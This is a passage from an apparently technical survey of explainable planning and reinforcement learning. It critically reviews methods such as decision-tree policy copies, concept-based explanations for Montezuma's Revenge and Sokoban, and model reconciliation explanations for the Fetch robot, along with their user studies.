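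The summaries have a related problem. For search and rescue, a diagram has 8 nodes and the baseline's graphs have 534, but a diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover all 100. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users the most frequent diagram, but those 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. They point out that the number of arrows in a diagram takes only six different values, but this doesn't help a user much, since two diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in quite different orders.

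### Two studies of the team explanations

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant used both kinds of summary, half of them starting with the new kind, and answered six questions with each. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. The baseline showed a separate flowchart for each robot with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The new version converted the three most frequent diagrams into tables of which robots do which tasks and lists of rules about task order, without showing the diagrams themselves.

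Participants answered 4.25 of the 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts (*p* ≤ 0.01, *d* = 0.96). But they didn't like the new summaries much better. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher (*p* ≤ 0.04), and with seven tests that one result could easily be chance. The researchers had told participants their scores before asking for the ratings, which should have helped the new summaries. They suggest that people were more used to flowcharts. The flowcharts can also mislead, because the most likely sequences for each robot considered separately may not combine into the most likely plan for the team.

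The second study tested the answers to questions. Each of its 21 participants again used both methods, this time on a rescue mission with four robots and four tasks, and answered two questions of each type per method. The differences were very large:

| Question | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| When | 2.16 |
| Why not | 2.96 |
| What | 2.69 |

These values appear to be the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the individual improvements. A high value therefore means nearly everyone improved by a similar amount, and it isn't comparable to the *d* of a study with separate groups. This time all seven ratings were significantly higher as well (*r* between 0.39 and 0.49), and the extra information about uncertainty didn't slow people down.

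Effects that large usually mean that one group was given the answer. In one example, the explanation lists two tasks that will come next and one that may, and the question asks participants to select every task that could come next, so they only have to copy all three. The baseline never lists tasks that may come next, so its readers couldn't have known about the third. The "why not" questions are better evidence of understanding, because participants had to apply what they had read to a second map. But everyone saw some explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with the map alone.

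### Fitting a readable copy to the agent

Each formula covers one question about one action. To make a whole policy readable, researchers can train a small model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent's choices. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does this for agents that play the Atari games Ms. Pacman and RoadRunner. It adapts SILVER, an earlier method that handled only simple tasks with two actions.

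Their method starts from Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose an agent with two input features, A and B, goes left with probability 0.2 when we know neither feature, 0.5 when we know only A, 0.4 when we know only B, and 0.9 when we know both. Learning A adds 0.3 to the probability if we learn it before B and 0.5 if we learn it after B, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Learning B adds 0.2 if we learn it before A and 0.4 if we learn it after A, so B's Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, which is the rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

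The copy is then built in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses each game image into 16 numbers, and the program computes a Shapley value for each of them in states from 1,000 games.
2. The program sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values end up together.
3. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state about equally far from both centres. Ms. Pacman has 9 actions, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 of these boundary states.
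4. It asks the agent which action it would take in each boundary state, and fits a decision tree or a regression to the answers.

Step 4 is the "RL-guided labelling" in the paper's title. When the agent had two actions, the original method could guess its choice from the nearest cluster, but with nine actions, a state may lie close to several clusters.

Thirty-six examples are very few for a game with nine actions. The copies also vary a lot in fidelity, the percentage of states in which the copy and the agent choose the same action. One regression matched its Ms. Pacman agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. One decision tree matched its RoadRunner agent in only 54.7% of states but scored more points than the agent.

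*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states. It runs the trained agent for 1,000 games, records every state the agent visits and the action it takes there, and fits the copy to all of them. It uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The decision trees scored nearly the same as two of the three Ms. Pacman agents, and earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the scores of two RoadRunner agents. The remaining agent in each game took the same action in every recorded state, so its tree is a single leaf. Such a tree is perfectly readable and faithful, but developers would mainly use it to detect that the agent is broken.

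Fidelity and score also diverged in a simulated moon landing. For one agent, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of the agent's score. A logistic regression matched the agent less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned 198.4% of the agent's score.

### Can people predict the agent from the copy?

In both papers' studies, people used a decision tree for Ms. Pacman to work out an action in each of four states, then rated their trust in the tree. Qian and Zhao had 30 participants, all with some training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues had 50. The correct answer was whatever the tree would do, so neither study measured how well people predict the agent. The main text of the SILVER paper describes the measures but gives no accuracy figure, and *ReShap* presents the responses only as charts.

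It's also doubtful that these are two separate studies of two methods. *ReShap* lists the values participants received for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. But the *ReShap* tree that the questions supposedly refer to splits on features 13, 7 and 11, at thresholds of about 1, 2 and 20, so participants couldn't have used it to answer them. The values do fit the tree in the SILVER paper, which splits on features 12, 4 and 2 at thresholds in the thousands and gives action 7 for the second question. The researchers may have added participants to the earlier study or reused its questions with new people; the published descriptions don't make clear which. Either way, the results don't measure how readable *ReShap*'s own trees are.

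Even perfect scores would show only that people can follow if-then rules. Suppose participants name the tree's action correctly 90% of the time and the tree matches the agent 80% of the time. They would then predict the agent's action correctly between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often their mistakes coincide with the tree's.

The rules are also hard to understand when their features have no obvious meaning. In one worked example, a state reaches action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A user can check those numbers and still not know whether they relate to a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit. Qian and colleagues use a language model to put such paths into words, with results like "The agent executed Action 7 because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold". Such sentences are fluent and describe the tree accurately,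 but they are about as informative as the empty explanations that Shymanski and colleagues tested. In the moon landing, the features are physical quantities, so a path through the tree amounts to "falling fast and not rotating much to one side, so fire the main engine", which a user can understand and question.

*ReShap* also measures fidelity and score on the full trees but prints only their first three levels, to keep them legible. A reader therefore sees a simplified version of a tree that imitates the agent, and its fidelity to the agent may be lower than the published figure.

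### Understanding a copy that is sometimes wrong

The usefulness of a tree with 98% average fidelity depends on which states make up the other 2%. Suppose a ghost is next to Ms. Pacman in 20 of 1,000 states, and the tree is wrong in all 20 and right everywhere else. Its fidelity is 98%, but it can't explain how the agent escapes from ghosts. Users tend to ask about decisions that surprised them, and those may well be the unusual cases that a small tree leaves out.

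One way around the problem is to replace the network with the tree. The tree's rules then determine what the agent does, so a user who can follow them can predict the agent exactly. If a tree really does match the network's score in Ms. Pacman, there is little reason to keep the network. Qian and colleagues treat the score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary, which makes sense for a tree that replaces the network, but fidelity should come first for a tree that explains it.

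If the network still controls the agent, the explanation program can check the tree that copies it before using the tree to explain an action. The program can run the tree on the same state and give no explanation if the tree chooses a different action from the agent's. This prevents the worst mistakes and takes almost no computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent and the tree chose the action for the same reason. To test that, the program would have to change the state and compare them again. For example, if the tree fires the main engine because the lander is falling fast, the program can slow the lander down in the simulator until the tree's choice changes, and check whether the agent's choice changes too.

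## Explanations in the user's own concepts for Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

A decision tree that splits on "feature 13" doesn't help users who don't know what feature 13 is. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) builds explanations from the user's own concepts. The user names facts about the task that might matter, and a classifier learns to detect each one in the agent's states. A program then searches for the concept that explains why the user's alternative plan fails or has a high cost. The agent can still work with pixels or bytes of memory.

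Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984 in which a character called Panama Joe explores levels full of traps. On the first screen, he starts on the top platform and has to fetch a key. The agent's plan takes him down to the lowest platform, over a skull with a jump, and up a ladder to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might suggest two foils: Joe could walk left through the skull, or he could attack it. (The real game has no attack, but the researchers added one for the example.)

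The program can run both foils in the game's simulator. Walking into the skull kills Joe, and attacking it works but costs far more than jumping. A user who sees only a replay may not realise what went wrong, so the program names the reason:

- Moving left failed because it requires skull-not-on-left, which was false in that state.
- Attacking costs at least 500 when skull-on-left is true.

If a foil is as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it. The method keeps no record of what the user believes, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as model reconciliation with an empty user model.

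### A small model for one question

The program only needs to give the agent's model of the task a state and an action, and get back a cost and either the next state or a failure. A game engine can serve as the model, and so can a neural network that predicts the next state.

The program also needs only a small part of a symbolic model. A local symbolic approximation is a symbolic model, written in the user's concepts, that agrees with the agent's model throughout a region of states, such as all those within a few steps of the plan and the foil. For every state and action in that region, it must give the same resulting concepts, the same failures and the same cost as the agent's model. Its goal consists of the concepts that all the goal states in the region share.

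Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* shows how limiting an explanation to one region of the game can simplify it. A skull can't hurt Joe if he has a sword, so the general precondition for moving left is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". Joe can't get a sword on the first screen, so the precondition there is just "not next to a skull". The shorter version is easier to understand, but a user who applied it to later screens would be wrong.

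The method assumes that an action's preconditions are a list of concepts that must all be true. To express an "or", Sreedharan and colleagues treat a condition such as "not next to a skull, or has a sword" as a single compound concept. Any logical condition can be rewritten as a list of such "or" clauses, and the program can generate them without the user's help. But ten concepts are enough to produce 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible clauses, because each concept can appear in a clause, appear negated or be left out. The experiments used only individual concepts and their negations.

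Such an explanation is a justification in Miller's sense, because it describes the task as the agent's model represents it, not how the agent made its decision. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, borrowing a term from Langley, call it a preference account. An agent that has learned to jump at a particular spot by rote would get the same explanation as one that recognises skulls. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that users could trust an agent too much if it doesn't act according to its own model, and that checking for this would require an additional test.

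### Finding the missing precondition

To explain a failure, the program first finds the action that failed and lists every concept absent at that moment as a possible missing precondition. It then samples nearby states, mostly by taking random walks from states in the plan or the foil, and tries the same action in each. If the action works in a state where a listed concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, so the program removes it from the list.

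Here is an invented search with four candidates and four sampled states:

| State | skull-not-on-left | has-key | on-top-platform | beside-ladder | Moving left | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | no | no | no | no | fails | all four |
| Sample 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | works | all but has-key |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | no | yes | works | skull-not-on-left, beside-ladder |
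| Sample 3 | no | no | no | yes | fails | no change |
| Sample 4 | yes | no | no | no | works | skull-not-on-left |

The program ignores the third sample because a failure doesn't show which precondition was missing. The other three samples eliminate everything except the skull.

The same search can explain a foil in which every action works but Joe never reaches the key. The program adds an imaginary last action that succeeds only in goal states, then looks for that action's missing precondition. If several preconditions are missing, the program tells the user about only one, consistent with Miller's finding that people give selective explanations. A user who corrects that problem may then run into another.

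If the user had never mentioned skulls, the other three candidates would all be eliminated by the fourth sample, leaving an empty list. This would mean that none of the user's concepts distinguishes the failed state from those in which moving left works. The program can then report that a concept is missing and prompt the user for more, instead of giving a wrong reason.

But a non-empty list doesn't show that the vocabulary is complete. Suppose the user of the delivery robot that stops delivering when everyone has gone home has a word for "lights on" but hasn't thought of "someone in the office". If the lights are off exactly when the office is empty in every sampled state, the list will still include "lights on". The mistake will show up only if the program samples a state where the lights are on in an empty office or off in an occupied one.

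### Finding what makes a foil expensive

When a foil works but costs too much, the program looks for lower bounds on the cost of its actions. For a given set of concepts, it finds the sampled states in which all of them are true and records the action's lowest cost among those states. For example, it might find that "attacking costs at least 500 when skull-on-left is true". Adding a concept to the set can only rule out states, so the minimum cannot fall.

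The program has to find a set of concepts for each step of the foil such that the minimum costs add up to more than the cost of the plan. This invented example is based on one of the researchers' versions of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes a box to a target. A move costs 1, and a push costs 1 if a switch is on and 10 if it is off. The agent's plan visits the switch first and takes 6 moves and 3 pushes, so it costs 9. The user's foil skips the switch and takes only 2 moves and 3 pushes, but it costs 2 + 3 × 10 = 32.

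Without any concepts, the program can show only that each action costs at least 1, so the foil costs at least 5, which isn't enough to rule it out. With one concept per step, the program can show that a push costs at least 10 when switch-off is true. This raises the foil's minimum cost to 32, which explains why the plan is better.

The algorithm starts with at most one concept per step and raises the limit until the total exceeds the plan's cost. If the limit reaches the size of the whole vocabulary and the total is still too low, the algorithm reports that a concept is missing. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't always give the shortest explanation. In the example, mentioning the switch for a single push would be enough, since 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 already exceeds 9, but the algorithm picks the concept set with the highest apparent cost for every step.

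These bounds come from samples, so they can be too high. If the sampler never visits a state in which Joe can attack the skull at a cost of 300, the program will wrongly report that an attack costs at least 500.

### How confident the program should be

A concept that is present every time an action works may be a precondition, or it may just be common. For instance, Joe is nearly always on a screen with a key, but he doesn't need a key on the screen to walk. The program therefore calculates the probability that each remaining concept is a precondition.

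The idea is easiest to see without any classifier errors. Suppose the program starts with a prior probability of one half that the concept is a precondition, and that the concept is true in a share *p* of all states. If it is a precondition, it must be present whenever the action works. If it isn't, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is as common in those states as anywhere else, so the probability of finding it *n* times out of *n* is *p*ⁿ, provided the samples are independent. By Bayes' rule, after *n* successful executions with the concept present:

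*P*(precondition) = 1 / (1 + *p*ⁿ)

Ten successes raise the probability to 0.999 if the concept is true in half of all states, but to only 0.74 if it is true in 90% of states, because it could then easily be true all ten times by chance.

The lowest confidence in the experiments was 0.511, for a Montezuma's Revenge foil, because the missing precondition was a very common concept. In that game, the rarest of the researchers' concepts was true in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negation was true in 99.95%. With *p* = 0.9995, the formula gives a confidence of 0.511 after about 88 successes. Reaching 0.95 would take about 5,900, but the search was limited to 500 samples.

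The program had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples, so it wasn't guessing, even though the score was only 0.511. If the user's list were certain to contain the right concept, the last one left would have to be the answer, and the textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues allows the search to stop early in that case. With a score this low, the real reason could still be something nobody named.

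Some correct explanations received low confidence scores, which makes it hard to choose a confidence threshold. Sreedharan and colleagues want the system to withhold explanations below a minimum confidence, which a designer could set according to the harm a wrong explanation might do. The appendix gives an average of 0.5044 for the three foils from the first screen. That average can't be right if the lowest of the three scores was 0.511, but both figures suggest that all three were barely above one half. The fourth foil, from a later screen, scored 0.8604. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore probably have blocked three of the four correct explanations.

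Classifier errors are another problem, because the simple search eliminates a true precondition if the classifier fails to detect it even once. In Montezuma's Revenge, some of these errors eliminated the right answer and left an empty list, so classifier noise looked like a gap in the vocabulary. The version used in the experiments instead lowers a candidate's probability and removes the candidate only if that probability falls below 0.01.

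Suppose a concept is true in 90% of states, and its classifier misses it in 1% of those states and never reports it falsely. The action works, but the classifier reports the concept as absent. If the concept is a precondition, the classifier must have missed it, which has probability 0.01. If it isn't a precondition, the concept was either absent or missed, which has probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. With a starting probability of one half, the probability that the concept is a precondition falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.109), or about 0.08. A second such report in a row lowers it below 0.01, and the program drops the concept.

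The confidence calculation for costs works in much the same way. If an action rarely costs 10 or more, but always does when a certain concept is present, the concept is probably part of the reason. In the two Sokoban cost experiments, average confidence was 0.9996 and 0.998.

High scores are reliable only to the extent that concepts unrelated to an action are equally common whether or not the action works. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this assumption in the Sokoban version with the switch and found a difference of at most 0.018 for any such concept. The corresponding assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to 0.1135.

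They also treated the concepts as independent to simplify the calculation, although they noticed that many of the users' concepts were correlated or described the same thing. If a concept nearly always coincides with the real precondition, the evidence for it will be almost as strong. Suppose "lights on" is true in half of all states, but in every state where the robot delivers. Ten deliveries then give it a confidence of 0.999, even if the real precondition is that someone is in the office.

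This matters because the user chooses the concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations in the user's terms could easily feed confirmation bias, and they present the confidence measure partly as a safeguard. The measure does protect against concepts unrelated to the failure. But someone who already believes the lights control the robot will offer "lights on" and probably not "someone in the office", and the system may then confirm their theory with a high score.

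### What the search found in the two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the precondition search on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and one version of Sokoban. In the Montezuma foils, Joe walked right instead of jumping, walked off a ledge instead of taking the ladder, walked left into the skull, and climbed down towards a crab instead of waiting. The researchers counted a move as a failure if it killed Joe or left him where he was, which gave the search more preconditions to find.

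The researchers wrote ten concepts for each Montezuma screen. For most concepts, they used the game's memory to label about 600 examples and twice as many counterexamples. The classifiers were right 99.72% of the time on average. Counting negations, the search had 20 concepts to choose from, and it found the expected precondition for every foil.

The researchers played the game to produce the foils and chose concepts they thought relevant, so the right answer was always on the list. The test shows that the search can pick the one right answer out of 20, but not that real users would have supplied it.

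The Sokoban tests come closer to that. Students unfamiliar with the research played the game in a browser, then described the concepts they thought were relevant to particular actions. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for the version with the switch, and seven produced 38 for a version in which pushing the box from a pink cell has a cost of 10. The search found the right explanation in both versions, from lists of 36 and 64 concepts including negations.

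The researchers still had to do a lot of work on the students' answers. They merged duplicates, dropped four concepts they couldn't understand, and wrote scripts to find examples of each of the others. They also kept only concepts that appeared often enough to train a classifier, which left 18 and 32 concepts. In a real application, this filter could remove the concept that matters, since users often ask about unusual situations.

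### What people thought of the explanations

In the first user study, participants chose between a concept-based explanation and a simpler one. For failures, the simpler explanation showed the state and reported that the action couldn't be executed there. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred to hear which precondition was missing. For high-cost foils, the simpler explanation listed the exact cost of every action, and 16 of 20 participants preferred the version that connected costs to concepts.

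The 16 comes from a table in the main text, but the appendix gives 14. A two-sided binomial test is significant for 16 out of 20 (*p* ≈ 0.01) but not for 14 (*p* ≈ 0.12). The published value of 0.03 matches neither count.

The result for failures is much stronger, but the alternative explanation, "The action can't be executed here," was weak because it gave no reason. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that people rated a robot's move more highly when it came with a reason. Participants also didn't consider the concept-based explanations complete, rating their completeness 3.47 out of 5 for failures and 3.21 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked in the failed state.

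The second study tested whether explanations help people solve a task. Students played the version of Sokoban in which the box won't move until the switch is on. They had three minutes, with a bonus for the fastest players. Anyone who pushed the box too early saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read that the precondition about the switch had not been met. The other saw a saliency map from a trained agent and was told that an AI would focus on the highlighted areas.

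| | Concepts | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time in seconds | 43.78 ± 12.59 | 134.24 ± 61.72 |
| Average number of steps | 35.87 ± 9.69 | 52.64 ± 11.11 |

Both differences are statistically significant (*p* = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). This is better evidence than a stated preference, because players had to use what they had learned. However, all the participants were students, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. The published account doesn't include which groups those 12 were in, and the comparison could be biased if most were in the same group.

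The average times also call for caution. The appendix describes the ± values as 95% confidence intervals. An interval as wide as ±62 seconds is possible for 25 people only if some of them took longer than three minutes, so the limit can't have applied to every recorded time. A few very slow players may have raised the saliency group's average a lot. The number of steps is probably a better guide to the size of the effect, and the saliency group needed about 1.5 times as many steps.

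The choice of baseline probably mattered even more. Telling people that the switch is off comes very close to telling them what to do. The saliency map also highlighted the switch, but players had to find it among the other highlighted areas and guess its purpose. Sreedharan and colleagues chose saliency maps because they knew of no other method that could explain these failures without extra knowledge of the task. Such maps have done badly in other tests too. A third group with no explanation would have shown whether the maps helped people or slowed them down.

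The study also measured people's understanding of the rules of Sokoban rather than their understanding of an agent. That suits the method, since its explanations are about the task. But the study doesn't show whether reading that moving left requires skull-not-on-left would help someone predict what the Montezuma agent will do next.

### When outcomes are uncertain or facts are hidden

All these experiments used games in which an action always has the same result. In their appendix, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest how to adapt the method when outcomes are uncertain. The program would run the foil many times, pick the worst, best or most likely runs, and use the same two searches to explain a failure or a cost in those runs.

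None of these choices reflects the average cost. If the office robot jams in the gap one time in twenty, going straight with its arm out costs less on average than the detour. The worst run would still make the gap look like a terrible choice, and the program would explain, correctly but misleadingly, that going through with the arm out can cost 42. If the robot jams one time in ten, the detour costs less on average, but the gap would look better in both the best run and the most likely run. A program should therefore compare expected costs first and use individual runs only to illustrate the result.

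Some facts aren't visible in the current state. For example, a user may care whether the robot has already visited a room, or the agent may have only a partial view of its surroundings. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest training the classifiers on histories of states and actions in such cases. The symbolic model can then treat a concept such as "has visited the lab" like any other fact.

Users may also think in larger actions than the agent does. Someone who asks why a robot arm didn't pick up the cup is thinking of one action, but the arm's controller may represent it as hundreds of changes in joint angles. The system would have to learn which stretches of movement count as "picking up" before it could look for preconditions. The appendix proposes this approach but reports no tests.

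### Who supplies the words

Asking every user to list concepts and give examples of each would be tedious, so Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database for each type of task, as other researchers have done for medical images. The concepts may then come from the people who built the database rather than from the user asking the question.

Alternatively, the agent itself can use human concepts, so that nobody has to translate its states afterwards. *LICORICE* trains agents whose networks pass their input through a layer of named concepts before choosing an action. Sreedharan and Kambhampati object that the vocabulary limits how well such an agent can perform. If nobody included a concept for the skull, the agent might never learn to avoid it, whereas an agent that works with pixels can still learn to jump over it, and the explanation program can identify the missing concept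 later.

Once the program has discovered a gap, it has to fill it. Asking for more concepts in general may produce many irrelevant ones. The textbook describes a more targeted method:

1. Show the user the state in which the action failed and a similar state in which it works.
2. Ask for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second.
3. Show more states in which the action works, to check that the concept is present in all of them.
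4. If it is absent from one, ask for a different concept.

Choosing similar states helps the user by leaving fewer differences to consider. The program could also use a saliency map to highlight the parts of the image that most affect the agent's decisions. The map would suggest where to look, and the search would test whatever concept the user came up with.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) introduces PRESCA, a related system for users whose preferences for an agent's behavior can't be expressed in the existing vocabulary. The user labels states as examples or counterexamples of the missing concept. PRESCA tries to learn the concept from as few labels as possible, then trains the agent to follow the preference. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) deals with vocabularies too imprecise to express what an agent can do.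 Its method combines recordings of the agent with questions put to it, and describes the agent's capabilities using concepts the user already has.

Both methods assume that users can recognise the relevant fact when they see it. This may not hold if the simulator models something new to the user. The system would then have to teach the concept and find an intuitive name for it. According to the textbook, there was no known general way to do this.

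### Getting concepts from vision-language models

Since then, robotics researchers have begun to use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to name the concepts automatically. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) shows the model a series of numbered images from a demonstration and asks for facts that are true in them. A program discards badly formed or duplicate suggestions, then learns preconditions and effects from the rest. *LICORICE* (2024) leaves the choice of concepts to people but tests whether GPT-4o can take over the slow work of labelling examples.

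*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to automating the four steps above. Its robot starts with a set of skills, such as stacking objects, but no facts or preconditions. It tries the skills in different situations and records which attempts succeed. The system then looks for a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill that its current symbolic model can't tell apart. It gives both to a vision-language model, which proposes a named fact that distinguishes them.

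The system keeps the fact only if it also helps to explain the other recorded attempts. This check is useful because a model asked for the difference between two pictures can nearly always find one. If the successful attempt was better lit, the model might suggest "the table is well lit", but that fact probably wouldn't help to explain the other attempts.

The same model also judges whether each fact is true in a new image, which may be a weaker point. *ViPlan* (2025) tested vision-language models on this job and found that many were at least 90% accurate, but that this didn't always lead to success on the task. One reason could be that errors add up. If a plan depends on ten facts and each judgement is independently right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time.

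Errors at this rate would also hinder the search in *Bridging the Gap*. Suppose the classifier misses a true precondition in 10% of states. The simple version of the search, which rejects a candidate at the first apparent counterexample, would keep the right answer through 20 successful executions only 12% of the time. The probabilistic version would tolerate errors better but need more samples. The *ViPlan* results date from May 2025, and newer models are probably more accurate. *PDDL-ART* (2026) also tests whether a vision-language model can recognise when an image doesn't show a fact and call another tool to check it.

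Some automatic methods produce unnamed symbols instead of words. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns preconditions and effects directly from images, but it represents each fact as a position in a string of ones and zeros. A planner can use these facts to find the shortest plan in the learned model, and a program could truthfully report that an action failed because bit 7 was 0. But Sreedharan and Kambhampati had already argued that symbols invented in this way are a poor basis for explanations, because they may mean nothing to the user. *CausalXRL* avoids this problem by using quantities chosen by experts, but it may be unusable for tasks where no suitable quantities are available.

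Yang and colleagues' facts have names, but the system selects them because they help a robot plan. An accurate name can still be unfamiliar to the user or suggest something slightly different from what the classifier detects. For example, a user might take "the mug is reachable" to mean that nothing is in the way, when the classifier responds only to distance. The textbook's pairs of states could also help. Before using a new concept in an explanation, the program could show the user a few states with and without it, then ask them to sort others.

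## A robot that corrects a known false belief of the user

The search in *Bridging the Gap* starts from an empty user model, so its explanations may repeat what the user already knows. Full model reconciliation starts from a description of what the user believes and looks for the false beliefs that make a plan seem wrong. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with an example about Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso it can raise and lower.

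The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. In the example, it has to carry a block to another location, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. The user doesn't understand why it tucks. The robot could avoid the question by following the plan the user expects, which works in some tasks, but here it might fall over.

The two models differ in three ways:

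| Action | In the robot's model | In the user's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| move | Requires a tucked arm and a crouched robot | Requires neither |
| tuck | Tucks the arm and makes the robot crouch | Only tucks the arm |
| crouch | Makes the robot crouch | Makes the robot crouch |

The robot could therefore make three corrections:

- A: Moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: Moving requires a crouched robot.
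- C: Tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

### When a correction counts as an explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compare models by writing each one as a set of short statements, such as "move has precondition hand-tucked". The statements cover the starting facts, the goal, and every action's preconditions, effects and cost. A correction adds or removes one statement.

A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model *M*ᴿ, the user's mental model *M*ᴴ, and a plan π that is optimal in *M*ᴿ. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a new model *M*′. Each correction either adds a statement that is in *M*ᴿ or removes one that isn't. If *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of the plan in model *M*, and *C**(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model, the test for success is:

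*C*(π, *M*′) = *C**(*M*′)

A plan that doesn't work in a model has infinite cost there, so it can't pass the test. The 2017 paper also counted corrections that only bring the plan closer to optimal as explanations, and called corrections that pass the test "complete". *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), a longer account, makes the test part of the definition of an explanation.

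The test covers every alternative plan at once, so the user doesn't have to suggest one the way Krarup and colleagues' users did. If the user does suggest an alternative, called a foil, the corrections only have to make the robot's plan work and cost less than the foil.

The explanation has to show the user both that the robot's plan works and that no other plan has a lower cost. Suppose a user thinks the lift is broken and expects a delivery plan with a cost of 10, but the robot takes the lift at a cost of 8. Once the user learns that the lift works, the robot's plan becomes possible in their model. But if they also believe that a shortcut from the lift would reduce the cost to 6, the plan still looks like a mistake to them.

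### All the possible explanations for Fetch

Three corrections can be combined in eight ways. If every action costs 1, the results are:

| Corrections | Cost of the cheapest plan | Cost of the robot's plan | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | No |
| A | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Doesn't work | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| A and B | 5 | Doesn't work | No |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |
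| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The simplest approach is to tell the user every difference between their model and the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a model patch explanation. It always passes the test, because the user ends up with the robot's model, but it can be very long.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that passes the test. For Fetch, it contains only correction A, "Moving requires a tucked arm." The user now sees that the three-action plan wouldn't work and that tucking the arm is worth including in the plan.

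This explanation can fail later. Suppose the user reads in the manual that Fetch must also crouch before moving (correction B). They still don't know that tucking makes the robot crouch, so they now expect it to tuck and crouch separately, in a plan of five actions. Although everything the user has learned is true, the robot's four-action plan, which made sense to them before, now looks impossible.

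A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. It is the smallest set of corrections that passes the test and still passes if any of the remaining corrections are made later. For Fetch, the researchers give B (moving requires crouching) and C (tucking makes the robot crouch). The plan is still optimal if the user later learns A. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a doctor who has to avoid contradictions as more details come out during treatment.

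According to the table, A and C together would do equally well and may be the better choice. A user who knows only B and C will think that Fetch could crouch instead of tucking its arm, at the same cost. This tie passes the test, but the user could reasonably ask why Fetch tucks its arm. Under Sreedharan and colleagues' stricter condition for a named foil, B and C would not answer that question. A and C would, because the user learns from them that the arm has to be tucked.

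The smallest explanation isn't always unique. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people tended to prefer corrections about the effects of actions. A designer could account for this preference by penalizing some corrections more than others.

A monotonic explanation is guaranteed to remain valid only if later corrections to the user's beliefs come from the robot's model. If the user forms a new false belief, the plan may look wrong again.

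### Why correcting the plan's own actions may not help

Another type, the plan patch explanation, corrects everything the user gets wrong about the actions in the plan. It is easy to compute and seems sensible, since the user is asking about the plan. For Fetch, all three errors concern "move" and "tuck", both in the plan, so the patch is the same as the full difference. The explanation is complete in this case, but two of its three corrections are unnecessary.

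In other cases, the plan patch leaves out the only correction the user needs. For example, the office robot's user doesn't know that going through the gap requires a folded arm. The robot plans to drive round the room instead, and the user is right about that action, so the patch is empty. Contrastive questions are often about actions the robot didn't take, and a plan patch doesn't cover those. It also doesn't cover false beliefs about the starting state, such as that the arm is already folded.

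| Type of explanation | Corrections for Fetch | Always makes the plan optimal | Always survives later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | A, B and C | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | A, B and C | No | No |
| Minimally complete | A | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | B and C, or A and C | Yes | Yes |

### Searching through models

An ordinary planner searches through states of the world. To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through models instead. Their program starts with the user's model and works outwards:

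1. It takes a model with the fewest corrections among those it hasn't checked.
2. It runs an optimal planner on that model to find the cost of the cheapest plan.
3. If the robot's plan works and costs no more than that, the program returns the corrections made so far.
4. If not, it creates a new model for each remaining correction and returns to step 1.

For Fetch, this could end after two checks, one of the uncorrected model and one of the model with correction A. But in general, *n* differences give 2ⁿ possible models, and the program must solve a whole planning problem for every check.

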